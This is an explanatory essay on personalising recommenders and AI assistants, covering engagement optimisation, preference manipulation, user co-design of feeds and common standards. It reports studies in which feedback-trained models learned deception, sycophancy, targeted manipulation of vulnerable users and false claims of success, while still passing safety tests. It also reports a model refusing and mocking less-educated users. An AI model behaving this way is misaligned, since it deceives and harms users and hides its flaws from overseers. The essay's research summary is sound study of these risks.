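Competition may add to the pressure. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media audiences. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Disinformation may have started from a low base, and simulated audiences may be easier to fool than real ones. But training for approval was enough to produce disinformation that nobody had asked for.

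### Changing the user to suit the system

The argument so far has treated the user's tastes as fixed, but what people see affects what they come to like, and the system then learns from their new choices. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) simulated recommenders trained on behaviour they had already influenced, and found that users' choices became more alike and less useful to them.

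Such feedback loops also occur in practice, and they can help users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studied a temporary campaign that kept affecting recommendations after it ended, because the system had learned from people's responses. Users also became more likely to watch what the system recommended, which suggests the campaign had revealed tastes the system had missed.

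The greater worry is that a system can gain by changing users' tastes. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because more content exists for them. Suppose Ana likes obscure documentaries and clicks on five a week. If the feed shows her popular clips instead, she clicks on only three a week at first, but after two weeks she has acquired the taste and clicks on eight. A system that maximises each week's clicks keeps showing documentaries, because five is more than three. But over ten weeks, documentaries earn 50 clicks and popular clips earn 6 + 64 = 70, so a system that maximises the ten-week total switches to popular clips, even if it has no concept of manipulation.

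In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested this incentive on simulated users. The users' tastes drifted towards those the recommendations could most easily satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. One recommender maximised immediate engagement. Another used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise its reward over time. The researchers then scored the items users chose against their tastes at that moment, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

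| Recommender | Current tastes (engagement) | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its users gained nothing when judged by their initial tastes. The short-sighted one shifted tastes in the same direction, though less strongly. The penalised version was also rewarded for choices that suited the other two sets of tastes. Its engagement was about 30% lower than the long-term system's, but it did far better on both of the other measures.

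Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they note that not every real setting will be like that. They also had to decide which changes of taste to count as suspect. A recommender that taught someone to love opera would score badly if it were judged only by that person's initial tastes. They used random recommendations as a rough substitute for how tastes would develop without a recommender. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a related rule, which limits how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from a baseline, but adds that the right baseline depends on culture and on the person's stage of development, so no formula can choose it.

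### Assistants that learn from approval

A developer can train a chat assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users. These ratings are free, unlike those of paid raters, and people may use a model more if it pleases them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried this with users simulated by other language models. The work is two years old, and the model they trained, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was far weaker than today's assistants.

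They chose four situations in which a bad answer could earn a good rating:

- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted support for harmful plans, and the model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.
- When a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, it learned to claim success or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
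- When users raised political questions, it learned to agree with even extreme views.

The model had already received safety training, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

Few real users would reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy conversations with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to recognise them and gave nearly everyone else proper advice. This is a form of passive personalisation. Recognising these vulnerable users was fairly easy in the simulation, because their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

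The safeguards worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than they had before training.

Two companies have since described what happened with real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained models to earn heart reactions, which users give to about one message in a thousand. In a live test, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A milder version received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. Safety scores fell for both. The strongest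 version also began saying goodbye unnecessarily, because people often give a heart at the end of a chat. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

The models had learned to game the measure, as critics would expect, but the result was mostly a more cheerful assistant that tended to end conversations. This is much milder than what Williams and colleagues found. Ending conversations is also the opposite of what a company seeking longer sessions would want. The hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where flattery might do the most damage.

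OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but users in the A/B test liked the model, so OpenAI released it, then began withdrawing it within days. The episode shows that an A/B test can favour a model that its developer soon judges unfit for release, though it can't show how much the ratings contributed, because several things changed at once.

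Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, suggest as a hypothesis to test that assistants may create tighter feedback loops than feeds do. An assistant writes its reply for one person, can learn from that person's explanation of why a suggestion was unwelcome, and may remember that explanation in the next session.

### Leaving, returning and answering surveys

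Defenders of engagement reply that people can leave a service that does them no good. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, users leave only when they expect a visit to be worth less than zero. The user who gains zero at a pull of 0.8 stays, although the same feed with no pull would be worth 4. Being able to leave therefore protects people from a net loss, provided they judge their visits correctly, but the company can still use up any benefit above zero. Competition would protect them further, since Feed B would have to offer more than 4 if Feed A were one tap away. It helps less with social networks, because Ana's friends may all be on Feed B.

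Users can also stay and push back. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) shows mathematically that people who know a feed is influencing them can limit the change in their opinions by consuming less. Shirali works out what users must give up to steer a system. Suppose someone wants calm music for work but gets distracted by a favourite singer. If the singer's songs hold her for 40 minutes at a time and calm music for 10, she must accept fewer than a quarter of the singer's songs to make calm music the better choice for the system. She loses some enjoyment each time she refuses a song, so steering is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead; otherwise, the system steers her. Shirali finds that even a small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes steering much easier.

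A stronger reply is that companies want people to come back, and clicks are a poor guide to whether they will. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that Facebook removed some measures of quality from the ranking for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube began to count watch time as well as clicks in 2012, clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Spotify has adjusted parts of its recommender to build listening habits over months, according to *Impatient Bandits* (2025). *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) uses return visits to distinguish benefit to users from engagement.

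This fits the two-selves model, in which the considered self decides whether to open the app. But people may also return out of habit, or because a friend sent a link. Long-term planning also gave Carroll and colleagues' recommender an incentive to change people's tastes. A company that maximises next year's use instead of clicks may waste less of its users' time, but it may also have more to gain from changing what they like. The same caution applies to OpenAI's promise, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

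Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies also survey users to learn when engagement is misleading. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish (hard to stop consuming). Suggesting breaks is another test. If many people leave at a break, impulse was probably keeping them there.

Knowing what people value does not settle what to recommend, because they may not choose it. One researcher ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it four months later, unwatched. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024), which that researcher co-wrote, gives each item one score for enrichment, its real value to the user, and another for temptation, its immediate appeal. In the model, people choose by a weighted average of the two and can always do something else instead.

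Suppose Ana gives enrichment a weight of 0.4 and temptation a weight of 0.6, and picks the option with the highest total. A documentary that scores 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation totals 4.4, while a game on her phone that scores 1 and 8 totals 5.2. If the service recommends the documentary, she plays the game instead and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends a decent drama that scores 5 and 6, the total is 5.6, so she would watch it and get an enrichment of 5. The best recommendation is just tempting enough for her to choose it over the game.

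To estimate the two scores, Anwar and colleagues assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. That is plausible for a film someone has finished, but less safe to assume for an assistant's answer, because users can't mark down errors they haven't noticed, and GPT-4o's thumbs-up ratings were also deliberate feedback.

### When engagement is a safe guide

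Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement does little harm if no item exerts a strong pull to continue and all items have about the same value. Suppose items are worth between 2.9 and 3.1, the time each one takes is worth 1, and the best possible feed holds people for two items, for a net benefit of about 4. If the pull never exceeds 0.1, users lose at most about 0.7 of that 4 when a company maximises engagement. If the pull can reach 0.5, the guarantee allows a loss of 3.5, nearly the whole benefit. The case against maximising engagement is therefore much stronger for some kinds of content than for others, and a company can't tell from session length alone which kind it has.

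The conclusion also assumes that users' considered preferences are the right standard. Ana may tell a survey that she wants fewer celebrity clips because that seems the respectable answer, even though she enjoys them after a long day. If each item in Feed B is worth 3 to her, ten of them bring a net benefit of 20, and the company was right to choose B. The worry about changing tastes depends on how easily tastes change. If Ana never came to like popular clips, the ten-week plan would earn 30 clicks instead of 70, and a system that planned ahead would keep showing her documentaries.

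Better measurement helps only if the company acts on it. A company that discovered it was running Feed B would lose four-fifths of its use by switching to Feed A. If it relied on advertising, it could also lose most of its revenue. Some critics therefore want laws on addictive design as well as better surveys.

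## The case for users as co-designers

A company that surveys its users still chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Advocates of co-design want users to help decide how a system adapts to them, because people differ and their behaviour is a poor guide to what they want. In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, DiResta and Kramer (2026) ask of social media, "why should the companies get to decide how you experience these apps?"

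### Participation and power

Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, as employers brought computers into factories and offices. Researchers such as the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with trade unions so that workers could influence the systems they would have to use. In the UTOPIA project of the 1980s, typographers and researchers designed tools for laying out newspaper pages, partly by trying out cardboard mock-ups. They believed that workers knew things about their jobs that designers did not, and that people deserve a say over technology that shapes their working lives. A company can act on the first belief without the second if it learns a great deal from its users but keeps every decision for itself.

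In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American policy adviser, proposed a ladder of citizen participation in urban planning that ranks participation by how much power people have. On the lowest two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials try to educate or "cure" people. Arnstein called the next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because people may hear and be heard but cannot make anyone act on what they say. People begin to have real power at partnership, and they have more at delegated power and most at citizen control. *The Right to AI* (2025) places users of AI on the informing or consultation rungs at best.

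Later scales adapt the ladder to technology. The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) has four levels: inform, consult, partner and empower. At the lowest level, a developer only tells people what it is doing. When it consults people, they can comment on topics it has chosen. Partners help choose the topics, and empowered people control both the agenda and the decisions, for instance through a citizens' jury. *Going public* (2023) describes a five-level scale that ends with boards of citizens governing datasets and the systems built on them. Ownership would go further, and *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) includes a cooperative, which its members own and control, among the possible business models for a social network.

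### Rating answers and correcting profiles

Rating gives users the least power. When Ana gives an answer a thumbs-down, she supplies data, and the company decides what it means and what to do about it. Feeds have similar buttons, such as "Not interested" on Meta's apps. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), who work at Meta, acknowledge in *Shape Your Feed* that such buttons are too coarse to show whether a user dislikes the topic, the creator or the tone.

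Editing a profile gives users more say, because they can correct what the system has inferred about them. The memory pages of chat assistants partly allow this. Tutoring software has done it for longer through open learner models, which show students the software's estimate of what they know, often as skill bars. Some versions only let students look at the estimate, some let them change it, and others let them challenge it. Mr Collins, a program for learning Portuguese that Susan Bull developed in Britain in the 1990s, showed its confidence in the student's knowledge next to the student's own confidence. If the two differed, the student could argue for their own rating or answer a test question to justify it.

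Suppose Ana got a question about loops wrong because of a typing error, leaving the software's estimate that she understands them at 22%, as in the earlier example. If she could type in 95% herself, she would skip the remaining practice, whether or not she understood loops. If she could only challenge the estimate, the software would offer her more problems, and three right answers in a row would take her past 95%. The software could also treat her claim to understand loops as weak evidence. If 80% of students who understand loops say they do, and 40% of those who don't say the same, her claim would raise the estimate from 22% to 36%. A right answer would raise it from 22% to 56%, even before the allowance for learning.

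Letting students see the model helps them catch mistakes and think about what to study next, but the case for letting them overwrite it is weaker. A student knows whether she is vegetarian, but she may be wrong about whether she understands programming loops, especially if she is a beginner. Co-design therefore suits preferences better than estimates of knowledge, where a test can check what the user says.

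### Asking for a different feed

A user can also tell a feed what to show. Instagram launched a feature for this, Your Algorithm, in the United States in December 2025, starting with Reels, its short videos. By June 2026 it covered the main feed and the Explore page for English-language users worldwide. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), users see an AI-written summary of the topics that influence their recommendations. They can ask for more or less of a topic or type in a new one. Some posts have a label, such as "From Running", that shows which interest led to the recommendation.

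The company decides what else users can ask for. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* pointed out that they cannot use Your Algorithm to get fewer advertisements. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, reported that they also could not use it to see more posts from accounts they follow, though Meta does offer a separate chronological feed of those accounts. Meta's models still select and rank the posts, and Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* states that these models and the signals they use change frequently. Ana's feed may therefore change even if she leaves her topics alone.

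Threads, Meta's text-based network, introduced Dear Algo in February 2026. A user writes a public post that starts with "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something, such as posts about podcasts. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), the request changes the user's feed for three days, and other users can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. The feature started in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Users choose the words and can cancel a request early, but Meta decides which posts match it and when it expires. Because requests are public, someone who asks for posts about coping with depression reveals that interest to other users.

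How much any such request achieves depends on the weight the company gives it. Xu and colleagues describe a Meta system that takes requests by tap, text or voice and then ranks posts with this formula:

`final score = α × match with the user's requests + (1 − α) × predicted engagement`

Suppose Ana asks for more cooking. A cooking video scores 0.9 for matching her request and 0.3 for predicted engagement, and a celebrity clip scores 0 and 0.8. If α, the weight on her request, is 0.5, the cooking video ranks higher, at 0.6 to 0.4. If α is 0.2, the clip ranks higher, at 0.64 to 0.42, although Ana's request is the same. She can change her request, but Meta sets α. Requests to see less of something have more effect, because the system gives matching posts a negative score and removes any that fall below a threshold.

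### Choosing who does the ranking

Bluesky, a social network that had about 40 million users in October 2025, lets people replace its ranking of posts entirely. Since May 2023, anyone has been able to build a custom feed and offer it to others. When a user opens one, Bluesky sends their identifier to the feed builder's server, which returns an ordered list of posts. Bluesky's app then fetches and displays their text and pictures. Greenwood and Garg (2026) note in *Paper Skygest* that Bluesky places no constraints on the list. The company still moderates the network and chooses the feeds new users start with, though users can replace them.

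Greenwood and Garg built a feed that shows researchers what the accounts they follow post about academic papers. It had about 1,000 users a day in its first six months. About half of those who got past the introductory notices hardly came back after the first week, but the rest kept returning. Most custom feeds are simpler and show everyone the same posts, so choosing one gives Ana control without personalisation.

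Users who can choose any algorithm may well choose one that learns from their behaviour. The For You feed on Bluesky uses collaborative filtering, an old method that recommends posts liked by people whose likes are similar to the user's. One developer runs it from a gaming PC in his living room, and about 72,000 people used it in April 2026, according to Willison (2026). Its popularity suggests that some people object less to inference itself than to who controls it and for what purpose.

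MySky, another Bluesky feed, also lets users adjust the ranking. It scores each post on how likely the user is to react to it and on how constructive it is, for example whether it offers reasons or shows respect. The two scores count equally until the user changes the balance, so Ana can set the kind of weight that Meta's system sets for her. She can also choose where posts come from and see why each one appeared. AT Protocol's *MySky* reports more than 60,000 daily users in September 2026. The builders still decide what counts as constructive, but they publish their code, so a dissatisfied user with enough skill could run a different version, though running the whole system costs thousands of dollars a month.

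### Drawing the controls

All of these products let people use controls that someone else designed, whereas in a design workshop users help decide which controls should exist. For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026) held seven workshops in 2024 with 21 social media users with diagnosed or self-reported depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. They chose this group because they expected feeds to harm it more than most.

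In groups of two to four, participants first placed their experiences on a board by how often each one occurred and how they felt about it. They then designed an ideal platform with craft supplies or on a shared online slide. The researchers asked questions but gave no advice on the designs.

| What participants asked for | Why |
|---|---|
| Separate buttons for liking a post and for seeing more like it | One liked psychology quote could fill a feed with inspirational quotes |
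| Several feeds to switch on and off | A distressing video could appear without warning and affect someone's mood all day |
| A way to remove a topic for good | Unwanted posts came back, even after one participant had blocked them about seven times |
| An "incognito" mode that leaves recommendations unchanged | Feeds treated watching in anger, or being unable to stop, as interest |
| Break reminders with the user's own conditions and wording | The platforms' reminders felt patronising |

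Participants did not want to abolish recommendations. They valued chance discoveries, and posts by people with similar experiences had helped some of them. They disagreed about details. One suggested a dislike button, and another objected that it could hurt the mental health of people who post.

The designs rest partly on participants' beliefs about how feeds work, some of which may be wrong. The study is good evidence of what these users found missing, but because nobody built the designs, it cannot show that the missing controls would make them feel better. Some of the ideas exist elsewhere. Bluesky users can switch between separate feeds, and Your Algorithm separates liking a post from asking for more of a topic. But the workshops gave participants no power to make any platform adopt the other ideas.

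### Deciding together

Some decisions affect everyone. Ana can adjust her own feed, but she cannot choose the defaults for other people or change what the ranking rewards people for posting. Cheng and colleagues propose letting users vote each day on temporary priorities for the feed, such as promoting local news, and letting communities design feeds around their shared values. These are ideas for discussion and have not been tested in trials.

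At least one trial has involved a chat assistant. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a language model, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this exercise to Claude's rules. Participants had more influence than in a survey because they wrote and ranked the proposals, but less than on the upper rungs of Arnstein's ladder because the company decided which ones to use in its product.

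A narrow majority vote also leaves nearly half of users with a feed they voted against, a problem that personalisation was supposed to solve. Individual controls therefore make more sense than collective decisions unless people have to share the result.

### Who does the work and who gains

Every control takes effort to use. Milton and colleagues warn that a button for every wish would produce an interface as stressful as the feeds people complain about. Writing a request is also hard, because people often fail to foresee gaps in their own descriptions. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an interview to help users find those gaps, but the interview takes effort too. Social Media Today expects most people to ignore Dear Algo, as they ignored earlier controls they had asked for.

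Advocates can reply that a few people can do the design work for many. Ana can repost someone else's request on Threads or pin a feed that a stranger built, and the developer of For You has saved tens of thousands of people from having to design their own. But Ana has to trust the stranger whose feed she uses, and users with unusual needs are the least likely to find a ready-made feed that suits them.

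A second complaint is that co-design becomes unpaid labour. Developers pay raters to compare answers, while users supply similar judgements for free. In the system Xu and colleagues describe, users' feedback trains the models that interpret requests and helps update Meta's main ranking model. A correction Ana makes for her own benefit may therefore improve a product that sells advertising to everyone. PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that Meta did not specify whether Dear Algo requests feed into long-term profiles or ad targeting.

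Ana gets a better feed in return for helping to train the company's models, and recommenders have always improved by pooling people's ratings. This exchange is reasonable if she knows about it and can refuse, but harder to defend if she can't correct her own feed without also training the models. Open code would let others benefit from the improvements, and a cooperative could share the proceeds with its members, but neither is typical of the large platforms.

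Participation can also be for show. Social Media Today argues that the perception of control is as valuable as actual input, because settings reassure even people who never touch them. That may be good business, but it is close to what Arnstein called tokenism. *The urban right to AI* (2026) applies the same criticism to user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports that come without enforceable rights. One test of a control is whether it lets users choose something that costs the company money. Your Algorithm fails this test on advertisements. Whatever Meta's motives were, it may still help Ana by showing her fewer celebrity clips.

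Finally, the people who take part are rarely typical. Milton and colleagues' 21 participants had an average age of 25, and 17 of them were white. *PILOT* (2025), a study of people building their own feeds, recruited seven participants through university chat groups. This matters mainly when a small group's choices become everyone's default, rather than when each person controls only their own feed. Milton and colleagues defend choosing the people most at risk by arguing that designs that work for them should also benefit others. For rules that bind everyone, organisers could instead select participants by lot, as for a citizens' jury, and pay them for their time.

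## The case for common standards

Some rules protect people only if nobody can switch them off. Defenders of common standards are happy for Ana's tutor to give her easier problems and for her assistant to use shorter sentences, but they want some things that neither her settings nor the company's guesses about her can change. They have at least five reasons, which support different kinds of standard.

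### What should be the same for everyone

Safety is the least disputed reason for common standards. A dangerous answer often harms someone other than the user, so the user's preferences can't settle whether an assistant should give it. A profile is also easy to fake. If an assistant explained how to grow a dangerous virus only to people it took for virologists, anyone could get the instructions by posing as one for a few conversations. Applying the same limit to everyone, whatever their profile, prevents this, but it also turns away real virologists.

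Another reason for common standards is that facts are the same for every user. Whether two medicines interact does not depend on what the patient thinks of doctors. But a system trained on human approval may still give a trusting patient and a suspicious one different answers, because people tend to approve of answers that match what they already believe.

Equal treatment concerns the quality of answers. Two people may need different explanations of the same tax rule, but both explanations should be correct and complete. An assistant that gives wrong answers to users with poor English fails this standard, even if its average accuracy is high.

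Qualifications need a common standard because employers and universities use them to compare people. If Ana's tutor tested her only on topics she had mastered, and Ben's tutor did the same for him, both might score 90%, and nobody could tell who was the better programmer. The questions can differ as long as the scale does not. Adaptive tests, which give harder questions to stronger candidates, often rely on a formula from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

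`chance of a right answer = σ(ability − difficulty)`

Here σ is the same function as before, so someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Suppose Ana gets half her questions right at difficulty 1, and Ben gets half of his right at difficulty 0. Their marks are the same, but by the formula, Ana's ability is 1 and Ben's is 0. Ben would have got only about 27% of Ana's questions right.

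The fifth reason is that citizens need some shared facts to debate public decisions. Suppose a town is voting on a bus lane, and one resident gets a cost estimate of two million dollars from an AI assistant while a neighbour gets five million from another. They will argue about the cost and may never discuss whether the lane is worth building. Each might be satisfied with the answer they got, so a survey of individual users would not reveal the problem.

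A common standard must apply the same rule to everyone, but the results can differ between users. Equal treatment may require a longer explanation for a beginner, and safety may require stricter limits for a child.

### Legal limits, company limits and a free zone

Kirk and colleagues regard the bounds of personalisation as a question of values that sets a person's autonomy against the stability of society. They propose three tiers, an idea from an earlier version of their work, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023). A lower tier can't permit what a higher one forbids. The top tier is the law, which rules out some content altogether. In the second, each company or developer community sets its own limits. In the third, users can adapt the model in any way that is technically possible and that the higher tiers allow.

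Four requests that Ana might make show how the scheme works:

| Request | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that a ten-year-old could read | Free zone | It helps her and creates few risks for others |
| A mocking, partisan tone about politics | Company limits | It is legal, but developers disagree about allowing it |
| An assistant that always takes her side on abortion | Company limits | It is legal, but people disagree deeply about the subject |
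| Material that incites genocide | Legal limits | No user should be able to personalise a model to produce it |

Kirk and colleagues themselves discuss reading level, politics and illegal content. The moral request is harder to classify. It fits their description of the middle tier, which covers legal behaviour that poses risks to society or divides opinion. But they also list respect for a user's values as a benefit of personalisation, so a company could reasonably let Ana decide.

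The middle tier therefore has to handle most of the difficult requests, and Kirk and colleagues expect companies to set its limits according to business ethics, community norms, strategy or profit. One developer might allow far-left or far-right models while another permits only centrist ones. Each company's limits apply only to users of its own product. That may be enough to maintain common standards of manners, but it does little to give people shared facts if half of a town uses one assistant and half uses another.

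Kirk and colleagues also mention John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which would allow personalisation that harms nobody else. Adjusting the reading level clearly meets that test. Political tone is harder to judge, because a partisan assistant does almost no harm when one person uses it but might when fifty million people do. Kirk and colleagues contrast Mill with Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas, philosophers who would ask whether such choices also serve the common good.

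### The risks to society

Of the five risks to society that Kirk and colleagues name, polarisation is the most closely tied to shared facts. They fear that assistants that keep giving narrow answers could entrench people's political or cultural positions and leave them less able to appreciate how others live. They base this prediction about assistants largely on research into social media, search engines and discussion forums.

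Another risk, called "access disparities", could take two forms. People without a personalised assistant might miss its benefits in education and health. Or poorer people might have to rely on a cheap assistant while others see a human teacher or doctor. A common standard of quality would help with the second problem but not the first.

The third risk is malicious use, since someone could adapt a model to write misogynistic comments in bulk, or use intimate knowledge of people to defraud them or steer their votes. The last two risks are the loss of jobs to more useful assistants and the environmental harm from extra computing and storage. These give little support to common standards, since an equally useful model without personalisation would replace just as many workers. Kirk and colleagues do not rank the five risks by likelihood or severity, so we cannot tell from their list how strict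 the limits should be.

### Tailoring the means and tailoring the ends

One way to reconcile personalisation with common standards is to set the same goal for everyone and vary how each person reaches it. A tutor can give two students different problems and hints, in a different order, while preparing both for the same examination. Mastery learning already works this way, since every student must reach the same threshold but the amount of practice varies. Likewise, an assistant can adapt the length, tone and examples of an answer without changing the facts.

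This works well when people agree on the goal and can check whether someone has reached it. For example, they can check whether Ana's Python program runs, however she learned to write it.

History is more difficult. Suppose two students are studying the 1947 partition of India, one from a Hindu family that fled from Lahore to Delhi and the other from a Muslim family that fled from Delhi to Lahore. If the tutor opens each lesson with the student's own family's journey, it varies only the means. But it also has to choose which facts to include in the rest of the lesson. If there are 20 important facts and a lesson has room for eight, the two students could receive lessons that have no fact in common, although every sentence in both is true. One might learn mainly about crimes committed by Muslims and the other mainly about crimes committed by Hindus.

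Keeping the facts fixed is therefore not enough, because the choice of facts also matters. The tutor could include the same six facts in both lessons and let the other two vary, or prepare both students for an examination on both migrations. Someone would still have to choose the six facts or write the examination, and historians and governments disagree about such choices.

With moral advice, the goal itself may properly differ from person to person. Suppose two people ask whether to move an elderly father into a care home, and one of them regards caring for parents at home as a religious duty. An assistant that ignored this would give that person useless advice. Both answers should give the same price for the home and the same medical risks, but the person who holds the religious duty should largely decide how much it matters. The father's interests limit that freedom, because they matter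 just as much even if his child cares less about them.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, takes this approach to the milder question of whether to get a dog from a shelter or a breeder. It approves an answer that gives the advantages of each and relates them to the user's needs, and rejects one that argues adoption is the better choice.

OpenAI is most wary of tailoring in politics. It forbids its models to help manipulate the political views of specific people or groups. In one of its examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters plans to vote for a certain candidate and asks the assistant to change his mind. The assistant should offer general arguments for the opponent but not arguments tailored to the father. OpenAI reasons that anyone could otherwise get tailored arguments by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

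Yet the approved answer still points to issues that might interest him "as a parent with young daughters". An AI system can use the same profile to choose information that suits someone's interests or arguments that target his weaknesses. To apply a rule about means and ends, someone must judge which kind of tailoring a given answer uses.

### Worse answers for some users

Equal treatment is easier to test, because researchers can pose as different users and ask a model the same question. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) did this with three models of the time, using 1,000 multiple-choice science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. They put a short first-person biography of an invented user before each question and compared the results with those for the question alone.

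In one experiment, they wrote pairs of biographies that kept the hobbies the same and the language very similar but changed the user's education. These are the percentages of science questions that each model answered correctly:

| User in the biography | Claude Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
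| Iranian, more educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude failed to give the right answer to about 4% of the questions when it was given no biography, and to about 31% when the biography described a less educated Iranian. Being Iranian made little difference for the more educated user, and having little education made a modest difference for the American, but the two together raised the failure rate sharply. GPT-4 showed no significant gap here. With another set of biographies, GPT-4's science score fell to between 93% and 94% for less educated users from the United States, Iran and China. Llama 3 did much worse with any biography, and worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one, so the extra text itself may have lowered its accuracy.

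Part of Claude's problem was that it refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users across all the experiments, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a user biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of its refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% of those to highly educated users. In one case, Claude would not explain when ovulation occurs, saying the question was unrelated to the user's interests, which included fishing and old cars.

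They suggest two causes. The training data may reflect human prejudice against non-native speakers. Training on human ratings may also discourage a model from answering people it might mislead, or encourage it to confirm what less expert raters wrongly believe. The experiment did not test either explanation.

There are good reasons not to apply these figures to today's assistants. The models are more than two years old, and far better ones have replaced them. The researchers also acknowledge that the invented biographies were caricatures. "Alexei", for example, explained in broken English that he came from a small Russian village and had little schooling. Real users rarely introduce themselves like this before asking a science question. Claude sometimes replied in broken English too and mentioned life "in my village", as if it were playing Alexei instead of answering him.

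But memory features now supply a description of the user automatically, so it is natural to test for the risk. The method also makes the line between means and ends measurable. Using simpler wording for Alexei would be a reasonable change of means, but choosing the wrong answer in a multiple-choice test can't be a matter of style. A developer could ask a new model the same questions with a thousand different user profiles and require its accuracy to stay the same.

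### Whose standard, and how much sameness

A common standard reflects the judgment of the people who set it. OpenAI wants its models to give a balanced answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, but a plain yes on whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, because it sees no valid opposing view. Both decisions seem sensible, but someone has to decide which kind of answer each question gets, and people disagree about many of them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) accepts that making a model more intelligent would not settle such trade-offs.

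Common defaults may also make everyone's answers too alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They compared the answers' embeddings by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. For the 25 models they report in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page.

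Jiang and colleagues worry that people who keep reading such answers will come to think more alike. They also had 25 people rate each answer in a large set. Models that rate answers, including those used in training, matched the human ratings less well where people's tastes differed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. A developer who relies on these models' ratings may therefore train a system as if people agreed when they don't.

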